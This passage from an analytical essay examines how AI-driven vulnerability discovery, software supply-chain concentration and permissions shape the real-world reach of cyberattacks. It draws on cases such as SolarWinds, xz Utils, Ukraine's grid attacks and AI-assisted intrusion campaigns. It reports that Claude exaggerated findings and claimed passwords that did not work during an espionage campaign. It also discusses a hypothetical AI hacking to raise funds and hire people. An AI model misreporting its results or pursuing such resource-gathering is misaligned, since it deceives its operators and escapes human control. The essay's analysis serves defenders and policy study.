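Dontje argues that the surge in disclosures should end because AI is working through a limited amount of old code, with flaws that built up over decades. Once developers have fixed those flaws and use AI to check new code before releasing it, disclosures should level off and then fall. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud made a similar prediction in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026). He expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers have the same tools.

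A small extension of the model shows when this would happen. Suppose developers add w new flaws to a body of software each year, and people find and fix existing ones at a yearly rate of λ per flaw. The number of flaws settles at w/λ. If w is 1,000 and λ is 0.1, there are 10,000 flaws, and people fix 1,000 a year. If AI raises λ to 2, they at first fix flaws at a rate of 20,000 a year. As the backlog shrinks, the rate falls back to 1,000 a year, and about 500 flaws remain. If Dontje's argument is right, disclosures should therefore rise sharply and then fall. Microsoft's advisories were still rising in October.

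New AI-written code would weaken this result but might not reverse it. If AI doubled the number of new flaws to 2,000 a year, about 1,000 would remain, still a tenth of the original number. Nobody has a good estimate of w. The audits of AI-written patches found many errors, but most were not vulnerabilities. Some AI coding work also reduces w, such as moving a program to a language that prevents most memory errors.

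The larger doubt is about λ, because the example assumes that people fix flaws as fast as they find them. If λ were about 0.4 a year, the rate estimated from Anthropic's open-source reports, 2,500 flaws would remain instead of 500. That estimate covers only the time after a maintainer receives a report, so the full delay is longer.

Better models can also find flaws that earlier ones missed. The 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla found were more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Code in which one model finds no flaws may therefore still contain many that the next can find. An attacker with a better model than the defenders have could stockpile these flaws and keep them for as long as that advantage lasted. Anthropic tried to give defenders the advantage by offering Mythos Preview to software makers first.

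Faster discovery makes systems less secure if their owners never install updates, because each patch reveals another flaw to attackers that stays open on those systems. An intruder needs a steady supply of secret flaws to keep getting into the utility in the first example if it installs patches within a day. But if the utility runs a version of the pump-control program that its maker stopped supporting years ago, the intruder can use public flaws, and more of these become available each time someone uses AI to find and fix flaws in newer versions.

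## Shared software as a point of concentrated reach

If a thousand water utilities use the same pump-control program, an intruder can reach them through a flaw in the program or by taking over the company that makes it, because the utilities will install the updates the company sends.

A *dependency* is software that another program needs in order to work. Many dependencies are *packages*, bundles of code that developers publish for others to reuse. A program that uses a package also depends on everything that package needs. The *software supply chain* is all the code, tools and people that contribute to a program before it reaches its users. In a *monoculture*, very many systems run the same software and so share its flaws.

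### A shared flaw and a bad update

A shared flaw is already in every copy of the program, but an attacker has to find each copy, connect to it and make the exploit work there. A bad update, whether malicious or only faulty, needs no exploit because the maker's delivery system distributes it, but it stops spreading when the maker withdraws it.

The damage depends on how many systems have the software, how automatically they install updates, and what the computer allows the software to do (its *privileges*). The numbers in this example are all invented.

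| | Attack through a shared flaw | Attack through a malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that run the program | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Organisations the attack can get to | 40% have a copy that outsiders can connect to: 4,000 | 80% install updates automatically: 8,000 |
| Organisations it gets to in time | Half have not yet patched: 2,000 | Half install the update before the maker withdraws it: 4,000 |
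| Organisations where it works | The exploit suits 10% of setups: 200 | All of them: 4,000 |
| Organisations where the program has full privileges | A quarter: 50 | A quarter: 1,000 |

If every organisation waited a week before installing updates, a malicious update that the maker discovered within that week would reach nobody. But a flaw they all shared would also stay unpatched for a week longer. It is also hard to delay every update. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) explains that on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, a package's maintainers can set exact versions for the packages they use directly, but not for the packages that those depend on.

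### How concentrated the dependencies are

A few people can publish new versions of code that a large share of npm packages depend on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the npm registry as it stood in April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. The paper defined a package's reach as all the packages that depend on it, directly or through others. Each of the top five packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of the registry.

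The average package used only 2.8 others directly, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Each of those packages ran with the full privileges of the application that used it, so a small text-formatting package could read any file the application could.

These figures count packages in a registry, not the computers that run them, and many npm packages have hardly any users. The most popular ones relied on only about 20 maintainers on average. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) reports an average of 49 in 2019 for the 10,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the Python registry.

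A newer count covers more languages but fewer packages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. Projects in Maven, the main registry for Java, had an average of 80 dependencies in total, compared with 84 in npm. Each direct dependency brought in an average of 24.7 indirect ones in Maven and 4.3 in npm, but this ratio greatly overstates Java's exposure. Maven's ratio is high partly because its projects declare few direct dependencies and partly because of a few extreme cases, one with a ratio of 198.5.

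Concentration also helps defenders, who can focus their efforts on fewer targets. Zimmermann's team estimated that thoroughly vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts. Defenders would also need relatively few people to cooperate. A 2022 census by the Linux Foundation and Harvard found that 136 developers had contributed more than 80% of the code added to 50 of the most widely used packages outside npm.

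### The monoculture argument and its critics

The classic warning about monoculture concerns Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits a unique and indispensable system or spreads from machine to machine. A government can concentrate its defences around a few unique systems, but not around millions of ordinary computers. If nearly all of those computers have the same flaw, an attack can spread among them.

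Spare machines don't help against an attack that exploits a flaw they all share. If two different systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If they are identical and fail from the same flaw, it is 1%. Geer's group therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. The trade association that published their work had opposed Microsoft's dominance during its antitrust trial. That is a reason for caution about the emphasis on Microsoft, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

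The 50% limit may also be too high. In the 2007 ACM Queue essay *The Evolution of Security*, Geer cites simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) identifies three weaknesses in the argument of the 2003 report, which he had co-written. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, security software and networks. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, because a company needs experts in each system it runs, and it may end up managing two systems badly instead of one well. Third, two kinds of system are little better than one, since an intruder who only needs a way in can pick the weaker. Schneier adds that patches can be developed and distributed quickly over networks,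 and that a monoculture helps because one fix works for everyone.

Storm is weak evidence for the point about settings, because it spread mainly through emails that people had to open. The point about the weaker system is sound, but it concerns the danger of a single break-in, whereas diversity reduces the danger of a general collapse. With the two systems above, the chance that at least one fails rises from 1% to about 2%, while the chance that both fail falls to 0.01%.

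### Log4Shell and Java4Shell

Two flaws in Java software test the claim that differences between systems protect most of them. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a package that programs use to log their activity. Google estimated that more than 35,000 packages, about 8% of Maven's central registry, depended on a vulnerable version, most of them indirectly. Attackers could use nearly the same method against very many products. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, but it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw.

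Java4Shell is a flaw in Java itself. Calif, which also found PHP2Shell, published it on 17 November 2026. One of Calif's researchers used OpenAI's Codex agent to find the flaw in about an hour, a first working exploit took two more hours, and the AI cost under $200 in total, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). About 90% of the 500 largest US companies use Java. In South Korea, it accounts for more than 71% of the programs in government information systems (Anews, *US, Canada, South Korea urge urgent patches for critical Java security flaw*, 2026).

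Far fewer systems were open to attack than these shares suggest. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the server must have a fairly recent version of Java and a recent Intel or AMD processor with particular instructions, and it must have been busy enough for Java to switch to the faulty code. An attacker also needs a separate exploit for each application. GitLab, which hosts software projects, concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw in the infrastructure it manages.

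On 19 November, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts to exploit Java4Shell but no confirmed successes. On 30 November, CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat. However, two weeks is too short to rule out careful espionage.

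The fix reached users at different times. OpenJDK, the open-source project behind most versions of Java, released it on 17 November, but each supplier ships its own build on its own schedule (Infosecurity Magazine, *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*). Two days later, Amazon and Ubuntu had released fixed versions, Debian had one only in its development branch, and Red Hat had none (GitLab, *Java4Shell*, 2026). Many products also contain a copy of Java that their owners may not know about. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

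Differences between systems seem to have protected most Java servers so far, partly because attackers have to adapt an exploit to each application. Calif has already done this for at least six products, including Jira and Jenkins, which many companies use to manage software development. If AI makes adapting exploits easy, the servers still protected will be those that lack the flaw or that outsiders can't reach.

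### AI models as a common source of flaws

Two programs can share a flaw without sharing a package if the same AI model wrote both. Suppose fifty companies each ask one model to write a password-reset page, and the model tends to leave out the same security check. A fix to a shared package can reach everyone who uses it, but these fifty pages would have to be fixed separately, and no catalogue would list them together. An attacker could ask the same model for such pages to learn which mistakes it makes, but would still have to find the companies and adapt the attack to differences between their pages.

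The evidence that models repeat one another's mistakes is mostly indirect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that buying code from two AI companies may add less diversity than it seems to, though the tests were not programming tasks and the 60% figure doesn't measure how often models produce the same vulnerabilities.

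Human programmers' errors aren't independent either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Relying on a few AI models could still make shared failures worse, because each model writes code for so many organisations.

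Language models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that don't exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models were invented. They collected more than 205,000 distinct invented names. When they repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

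An attacker can register a package under a name that a model keeps inventing and wait for people to install it. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer coding agents can look a package up before installing it. But the lookup only shows whether the package exists, so it won't catch a name the attacker has already registered.

### What attackers have gained from bad updates

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally caused the widest disruption in recent years. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's program ran with very high privileges, so its failure crashed the whole computer. Customers could not delay this kind of update, and staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service, but nobody gained control of their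 systems.

The SolarWinds attackers wanted control but used only a small part of their reach. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2020 the attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The government later found that the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the 18,000.

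The person behind the *xz Utils* backdoor had to spend years gaining access to the supply chain. In 2021, under the name Jia Tan, they began contributing to this small compression package, which most versions of Linux include. They did useful work and became a maintainer while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired original maintainer to accept help. In February 2024 they released a version with a hidden way into servers, which only the holder of a secret key could use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the backdoor before it reached most production systems.

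Writing that backdoor took great technical skill, but winning the maintainer's trust took longer, and no verifier could have scored the attempt along the way. An AI could write helpful contributions to hundreds of projects at once, so it might not need any particular maintainer to trust it.

Attackers can skip building trust by stealing a maintainer's account. In September 2025, a phishing message gave attackers access to an account that could publish 18 npm packages with more than two billion downloads a week. They added code to redirect cryptocurrency payments, but developers spotted the change within about two hours, and early estimates put the theft at under $1,000. Later that month, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to infect those developers' packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version infected hundreds more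 in November.

Other kinds of shared software offer similar reach. In December 2025, TechTarget's *News brief* reported that a group based in China had used malicious updates to browser extensions to infect 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users. On 16 November 2026, a researcher found malicious code in scripts from Optimizely, whose customers use them to compare versions of a web page. The code affected 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC. Visitors' browsers loaded the scripts directly from Optimizely, so the organisations had no update to refuse. The code stole payment card numbers, among other things, but Hackaday doesn't report that it gave access to the organisations' internal networks.

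| Case | Reach | Control gained | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Deep access to about 109 organisations | About nine months from the first malicious update to discovery |
| *xz Utils*, 2024 | Mostly test versions of Linux | None known | About five weeks, after more than two years of preparation |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | None | 78 minutes, then days or weeks of repairs |
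| npm account theft, September 2025 | Packages with over two billion weekly downloads | Some redirected payments | About two hours |
| Optimizely, 2026 | 178 organisations' websites | Code running in visitors' browsers | Unclear |

In these cases, reach led more easily to disruption than to control. A program can crash every computer it runs on, no matter whose they are. NotPetya, the destructive 2017 attack that began with an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread indiscriminately to companies around the world. But an intruder who wants to read a ministry's email for months has to learn how its network works and avoid its defenders.

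Wide reach also makes an operation harder to hide. If each affected organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing the intruder in a given month, the chance that at least one of 20 victims notices is about 2%. With 18,000 victims, it is practically certain that at least one will (1 − 0.999^18,000). One discovery can expose all the other intrusions, as happened when the security firm FireEye traced its own break-in to the SolarWinds update. This is probably one reason the attackers left their code idle at most customers.

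The other reason is labour, which AI could reduce. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. At that price, an attempt on each of the 18,000 SolarWinds customers would cost about $3 million, which a government could easily afford. But nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network, whereas 18,000 active intrusions would give many security teams a chance to detect the attack. Attackers who want lasting control would therefore still have to choose their targets carefully, though those who want disruption can accept being discovered after the damage is done.

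## What access to computer systems achieves in the world

An intruder in a computer system can often spy or steal with little further help. Intruders need more to stop a service for long, damage equipment or force someone to give in, and much of what they need lies outside the computer. This limits premise R3 of the reply from software, that skill in software converts into control over the things that software runs. In the table, an intruder already has full access to the town water utility's office computers and pump controls.

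| Effect | Example at the utility | What the intruder needs beyond access |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying plans of the pipe network | Time unnoticed, and someone who can use the plans |
| Theft | Redirecting payments to suppliers | A way to move and spend the money before a bank blocks it |
| Disruption | Making the pump-control program unusable | A service that staff cannot soon restore or run by hand |
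| Physical damage | Wrecking the pumps | Knowledge of this plant's equipment, and safety devices that fail to prevent the damage |
| Coercion | Making the town council change a decision | A demand the council understands, and a threat that survives being announced |

### Doubts about cyber power

*Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that the political scientist Thomas Rid later expanded into a book, argued that no cyberattack had yet been an act of war. Rid used three criteria from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war is violent, is a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and has a political purpose. He wrote that no known cyberattack met all three and that none had killed anyone. He classed political cyberattacks as espionage, sabotage or subversion (undermining people's trust in an authority). Critics replied that war can consist of destroying things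 without killing people. The dispute is partly about how to define war, and an attack that falls short of war could still achieve something important.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known attempt to cause physical damage through software. It sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months and continued enriching uranium.

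Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, estimated what the operation against Natanz cost each side and concluded that the attackers had very likely spent much more than Iran. She argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on how the attacker's benefits minus costs compare with the defender's. By her estimate, both sides valued success at Natanz at about a hundred times what they spent, so the cost would hardly have deterred either. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing her article for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, also thought the payoff mattered more than the cost.

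Slayton finds that the attacker's advantage declines when the target is physical equipment rather than an information network, but not that attacking always costs more. Her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) adds that both attack and defence get easier as an organisation becomes better at managing complex technology. AI could give either side some of that ability.

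### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why cyber operations so often disappoint the states that run them. He calls them subversive in a broader sense than Rid's, because the intruder secretly turns a victim's own system against the victim. Three qualities make such an operation effective:

- *Speed* is the time from starting work to producing an effect.
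- *Intensity* combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- *Control* is the intruder's hold over the system and over what happens when they use it.

Maschmeyer argues that improving one of speed, intensity and control tends to worsen the others. Intruders who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes. If they attack more systems, a victim is more likely to notice, and the effects may spread to the wrong people. More control requires longer study and usually fewer targets. Stuxnet had high intensity and, for a time, good control, but took about five years to develop.

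He tests the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all of which he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed days before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours, and the election went ahead |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within 6 hours |
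| Kyiv power grid, December 2016 | 31 months, including work on the first grid attack | A substation lost about 200 megawatts shortly before midnight | Manual control restored power in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed the data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | The data was unrecoverable, and Ukraine's output that year was about 0.5% lower |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Locked the data of about 200 targets, most of them in Russia | The damage was temporary and reversible |

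The 2015 blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population and about 0.015% of the country's daily electricity use. The intruders were lucky to get that far, because all three power companies had discovered the break-in months earlier and done nothing about it. The 2016 attackers had malicious code that could in theory have damaged equipment, but they entered network addresses in the wrong order, so part of the attack failed.

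NotPetya was the only one of the five to do measurable economic harm, and its makers lost control of it. It spread to 65 countries and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House assessed the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, most of it probably outside Ukraine. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers. Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union, which Russia wanted to prevent.

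The evidence for the trilemma is weaker than the table suggests. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 grid attack as the most severe because of the damage its code could have done, although the outage was much shorter than the one the year before. He also counts its preparation from the start of the earlier operation. If he had counted only the 12 months between the two attacks, the second would look faster than the first. One group, Sandworm, carried out four of the five operations, so they may reflect its habits. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) objects that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

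A later case fits the theory fairly well. In December 2023, hackers whom Ukraine linked to Sandworm wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. The attack was intense and slow to prepare, and Kyivstar recovered.

### Theft has the highest payoff

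The trilemma applies less well to thieves, who don't need to change a government's policy. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group that works for North Korea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said companies and authorities had frozen less than 4% of the money.

The FBI blames the same group for a theft more than four times as large. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Yeni Şafak's *FBI: North Korea stole $6B in crypto from Binance* (2026) reports that President Trump publicly doubted that North Korea was responsible. Binance suspended withdrawals, promised to cover the whole loss from its own funds and then reopened in stages.

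This time the response was stronger. By the following month, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, about 43% of the total, and a court had allowed the Justice Department to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*. The remaining $3.6 billion, if the thieves can spend it, would still equal about 12% of North Korea's annual output, which South Korea's central bank estimates at around $30 billion.

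Theft depends less on the physical world than the other effects do, because a cryptocurrency transfer moves the asset itself and the exchange cannot simply reverse it. The thieves then face the harder task of turning traceable tokens into money that a supplier will accept.

### The refrigerator attacks

Cyberattacks can cause physical damage without years of preparation. Overnight on 11–12 October 2026, intruders took control of refrigeration systems in about 700 French shops and food businesses, most of them supermarkets. The Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month’s cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours and that the supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros". At least 15 fires broke out (The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*).

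On 2 November a similar attack hit shops in at least nine other European countries. Attackers also targeted French blood banks that month. The Los Angeles Times reports that the attempt failed before it damaged any blood, and the Straits Times adds that staff had to move some of the blood to other cold storage sites.

These attacks took little skill. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that many of the controllers were old models that no longer received updates, and that the French ones were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Experts saw no evidence that AI was involved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later claimed, without offering evidence, that Iran had used a Chinese AI model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

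If default passwords were enough, many people could have spoiled the same food years earlier. The shops were safe mostly because nobody who could do it wanted to. Greater skill would have added little. The attack also took little knowledge of each shop, because hundreds of them used controllers from the same few makers. Maschmeyer expected this in 2021, writing that standard industrial equipment and more connected devices could make large-scale physical effects easier to cause.

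The attack was much less useful for coercion. On 9 November France blamed it on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. France also promised European sanctions and opened an investigation of the unit's leaders, according to The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*. Iran routinely denies such operations, and a state that denies an attack can't easily say what concession would prevent the next one.

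### What AI has done so far

The first widely reported case of AI doing most of an intrusion was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Dagens PS's *Cyberattacker ökar kraftigt när hackare tar hjälp av AI* reports that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the campaign. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic said only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

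Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided the human part of each stays the same size. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave no technical details they could use to check its account, and some doubted that attackers were getting so much more from the model than ordinary users did. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. These errors didn't alert the target, but the operators had to check the results.

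A year later, AI was still an operational component in only 8% of the threat reports that the security firm Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026)). In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped with tactical decisions and carried them out. The figure measures AI's share of reports, not of attacks or damage. It probably understates AI use, because victims usually see what an intruder did but can't tell whether AI wrote the commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI in late 2025 to work faster on reconnaissance, deception and malicious code.

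The quarter also ended before the first large wave of attacks linked to ARTEX, a program whose AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies had spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports an FBI warning of 13 November that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex operations, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

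Some of the figures reported for ARTEX overstate what it achieved. Infosecurity Magazine writes that an attack on customers of a backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this was the number of organisations where the attackers tried to sign in. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports a stronger figure from CrowdStrike, which said that a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

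The best-known confirmed victim is the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. An unnamed official said the EU's cybersecurity service had identified ARTEX. The disruption lasted about ten days and mainly affected internal systems for personnel records and medical expenses. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Staff still received their pay, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. Investigators had not established whether the intruders took any staff data.

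ARTEX has therefore made access faster and cheaper. The confirmed effects are stolen data and a disrupted personnel system. The French refrigerator attacks, which apparently needed no AI, did more visible damage.

### Which limits greater skill would remove

AI could have shortened the preparation for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, but it would not have prolonged the blackout. The intruders took about five months to get from their first deceptive emails to the systems that controlled the grid, then another 14 months to learn how to use them. If AI had cut the learning to a tenth of that time, the preparation would have taken about six and a half months instead of 19. The blackout would still have lasted about six hours, because its length depended on how quickly the power companies' employees could switch to manual control.

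AI most clearly loosens the limit on labour, as the ARTEX campaigns suggest. It also helps attackers learn about a target, as long as someone has written the information down. An AI that could read every manual and email on a utility's network would learn how the pumps work much sooner than a team of spies would. It might well have avoided the 2016 mistake with the network addresses, the kind of error a careful programmer finds by testing.

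Some facts about an industrial plant aren't recorded in any file. Engineers may have replaced a valve and never updated the drawings, or learned to ignore a faulty gauge. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested their code on real centrifuges of the same type, but few attackers can build a copy of the plant they want to damage, so most can't fully test their code before the attack.

Intruders also cannot use software to disable a switch that a person turns by hand, though a newer plant may have no manual mode, or may have dismissed the people who knew how to use it. People can also respond to an attack in ways that skill with software cannot prevent. For example, investigators froze the Binance money, and a butcher in Athens switched off his refrigeration unit's Wi-Fi connection after an attack on it.

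Researchers haven't settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus even about whether attackers had the advantage before AI. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. Maschmeyer, writing before current language models, thought AI might give attackers more control over large operations but would also help defenders detect them. Even if he is right that the three qualities trade off against each other, better AI could improve all three at once without removing the trade-off. In that case, Russia's problem in Ukraine would have been partly a lack of skill, and a much more skilled attacker could achieve more than Sandworm did.

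### When repeated effects become power

The effect of an intrusion ends when the victim recovers. To have power, an intruder must be able to repeat the effect or use it to gain something that lasts. An intruder can try to do this by holding a system hostage, stealing money to buy resources, or governing.

*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Suppose recovering without paying would cost R, the criminals demand D, and paying has a chance h of working. Paying then costs D + (1 − h)R on average, so it is cheaper only if D is less than hR. If R is $10 million and h is 0.6, paying makes sense only below $6 million. If good backups reduce R to $1 million, that limit falls to $600,000. In May 2021 the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut its main pipeline for about six days after a ransomware attack and paid $4.4 million.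 The criminals got a single payment, about half of which the FBI later recovered, and no continuing say in how the company ran its pipeline.

States can threaten infrastructure by keeping access to its networks, without locking any systems. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had been in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, since the networks were of little use for ordinary spying. The FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy still lists disruption among state hackers' aims in critical infrastructure.

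Unlike ransomware, such a threat is made before the intruder does the damage. To use it, China would have to convince the United States that it has access, but a specific warning would tell defenders where to look. A vague warning avoids this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting the previous December. If that made American leaders more cautious about Taiwan, China gained some power without disrupting anything. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. Maschmeyer notes a similar problem with Ukraine's blackouts, which some analysts read as a warning to NATO and others as a warning to Ukraine.

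Theft has longer-lasting effects because the thief can spend the money on things that remain after the victim patches its systems. US officials say that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to help pay for its weapons program. The reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that uses hacking to raise funds and hire people. But North Korea already had the factories, scientists and smugglers it needed to turn money into missiles. A thief without an organisation would have to find people willing to sell to it and keep them from betraying it.

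Attackers can also use stolen resources to steal more. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon described an ARTEX campaign as a "self-sustaining operation" because it used stolen access keys for AI models to run AI that searched for more keys. Suppose each stolen key lets the AI find k new ones before its owner cancels it. If k is 1.2, the stock of keys grows about 38-fold in 20 rounds (1.2^20), and if k is 0.8, it shrinks to about 1%. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved outside its own decoys, so k is unknown. It would fall as the easily found keys ran out and as AI companies cancelled stolen keys faster.

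Governing is the hardest, because people have to keep obeying. *A new and better quiet option?* (Maschmeyer, 2023) distinguishes three aims of subversion: manipulating an adversary, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. It concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with soldiers and local allies, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that cyber operations contributed.

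Suppose an intruder secretly controls every computer in a national tax office. They can change what people owe, and officials who trust the records will collect the wrong amounts. This gives the intruder influence over what people do, but only until someone compares the records with bank statements, old letters or what taxpayers remember paying. The more bills the intruder changes, the sooner someone will make that comparison. After that, the intruder can still delete the records and stop the state from collecting taxes, but they have no staff or courts to collect the money themselves.

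## How permissions, change control and old systems limit software's reach

Few intruders control every computer in a tax office, partly because organisations try not to give anyone, including their own staff, that much access. *Permissions* determine which data an account can read and which commands it can run. *Change control* is the reviews, tests, approvals and staged releases that a change must go through before it reaches a running system. An AI can write a change in minutes, but these steps can take weeks at a bank and much longer for aircraft software.

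### From written code to a running system

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an AI to fix how a program calculates overdraft interest. The engineer's account can edit a copy of the code but can't change the running program or read customers' balances. This follows the rule of *least privilege*, under which each account gets only the permissions its work requires.

Automatic tests run on the new code, and a second engineer reads it (*code review*). Neither engineer can install it. A release team or a system that the engineers can't alter does that. This *separation of duties* prevents a dishonest or careless employee from changing the bank's ledger alone. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to keep controls over their financial reporting, and auditors look for this separation.

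The release team then installs the change on a few servers, watches for errors and gradually adds the rest. How long this *staged rollout* takes depends on how fast customers use the new code, so faster programming doesn't shorten it. If the first servers handle 100,000 payments a day and the change breaks one payment in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one error is about 63% after a day and 95% after three (1 − e^(−3)).

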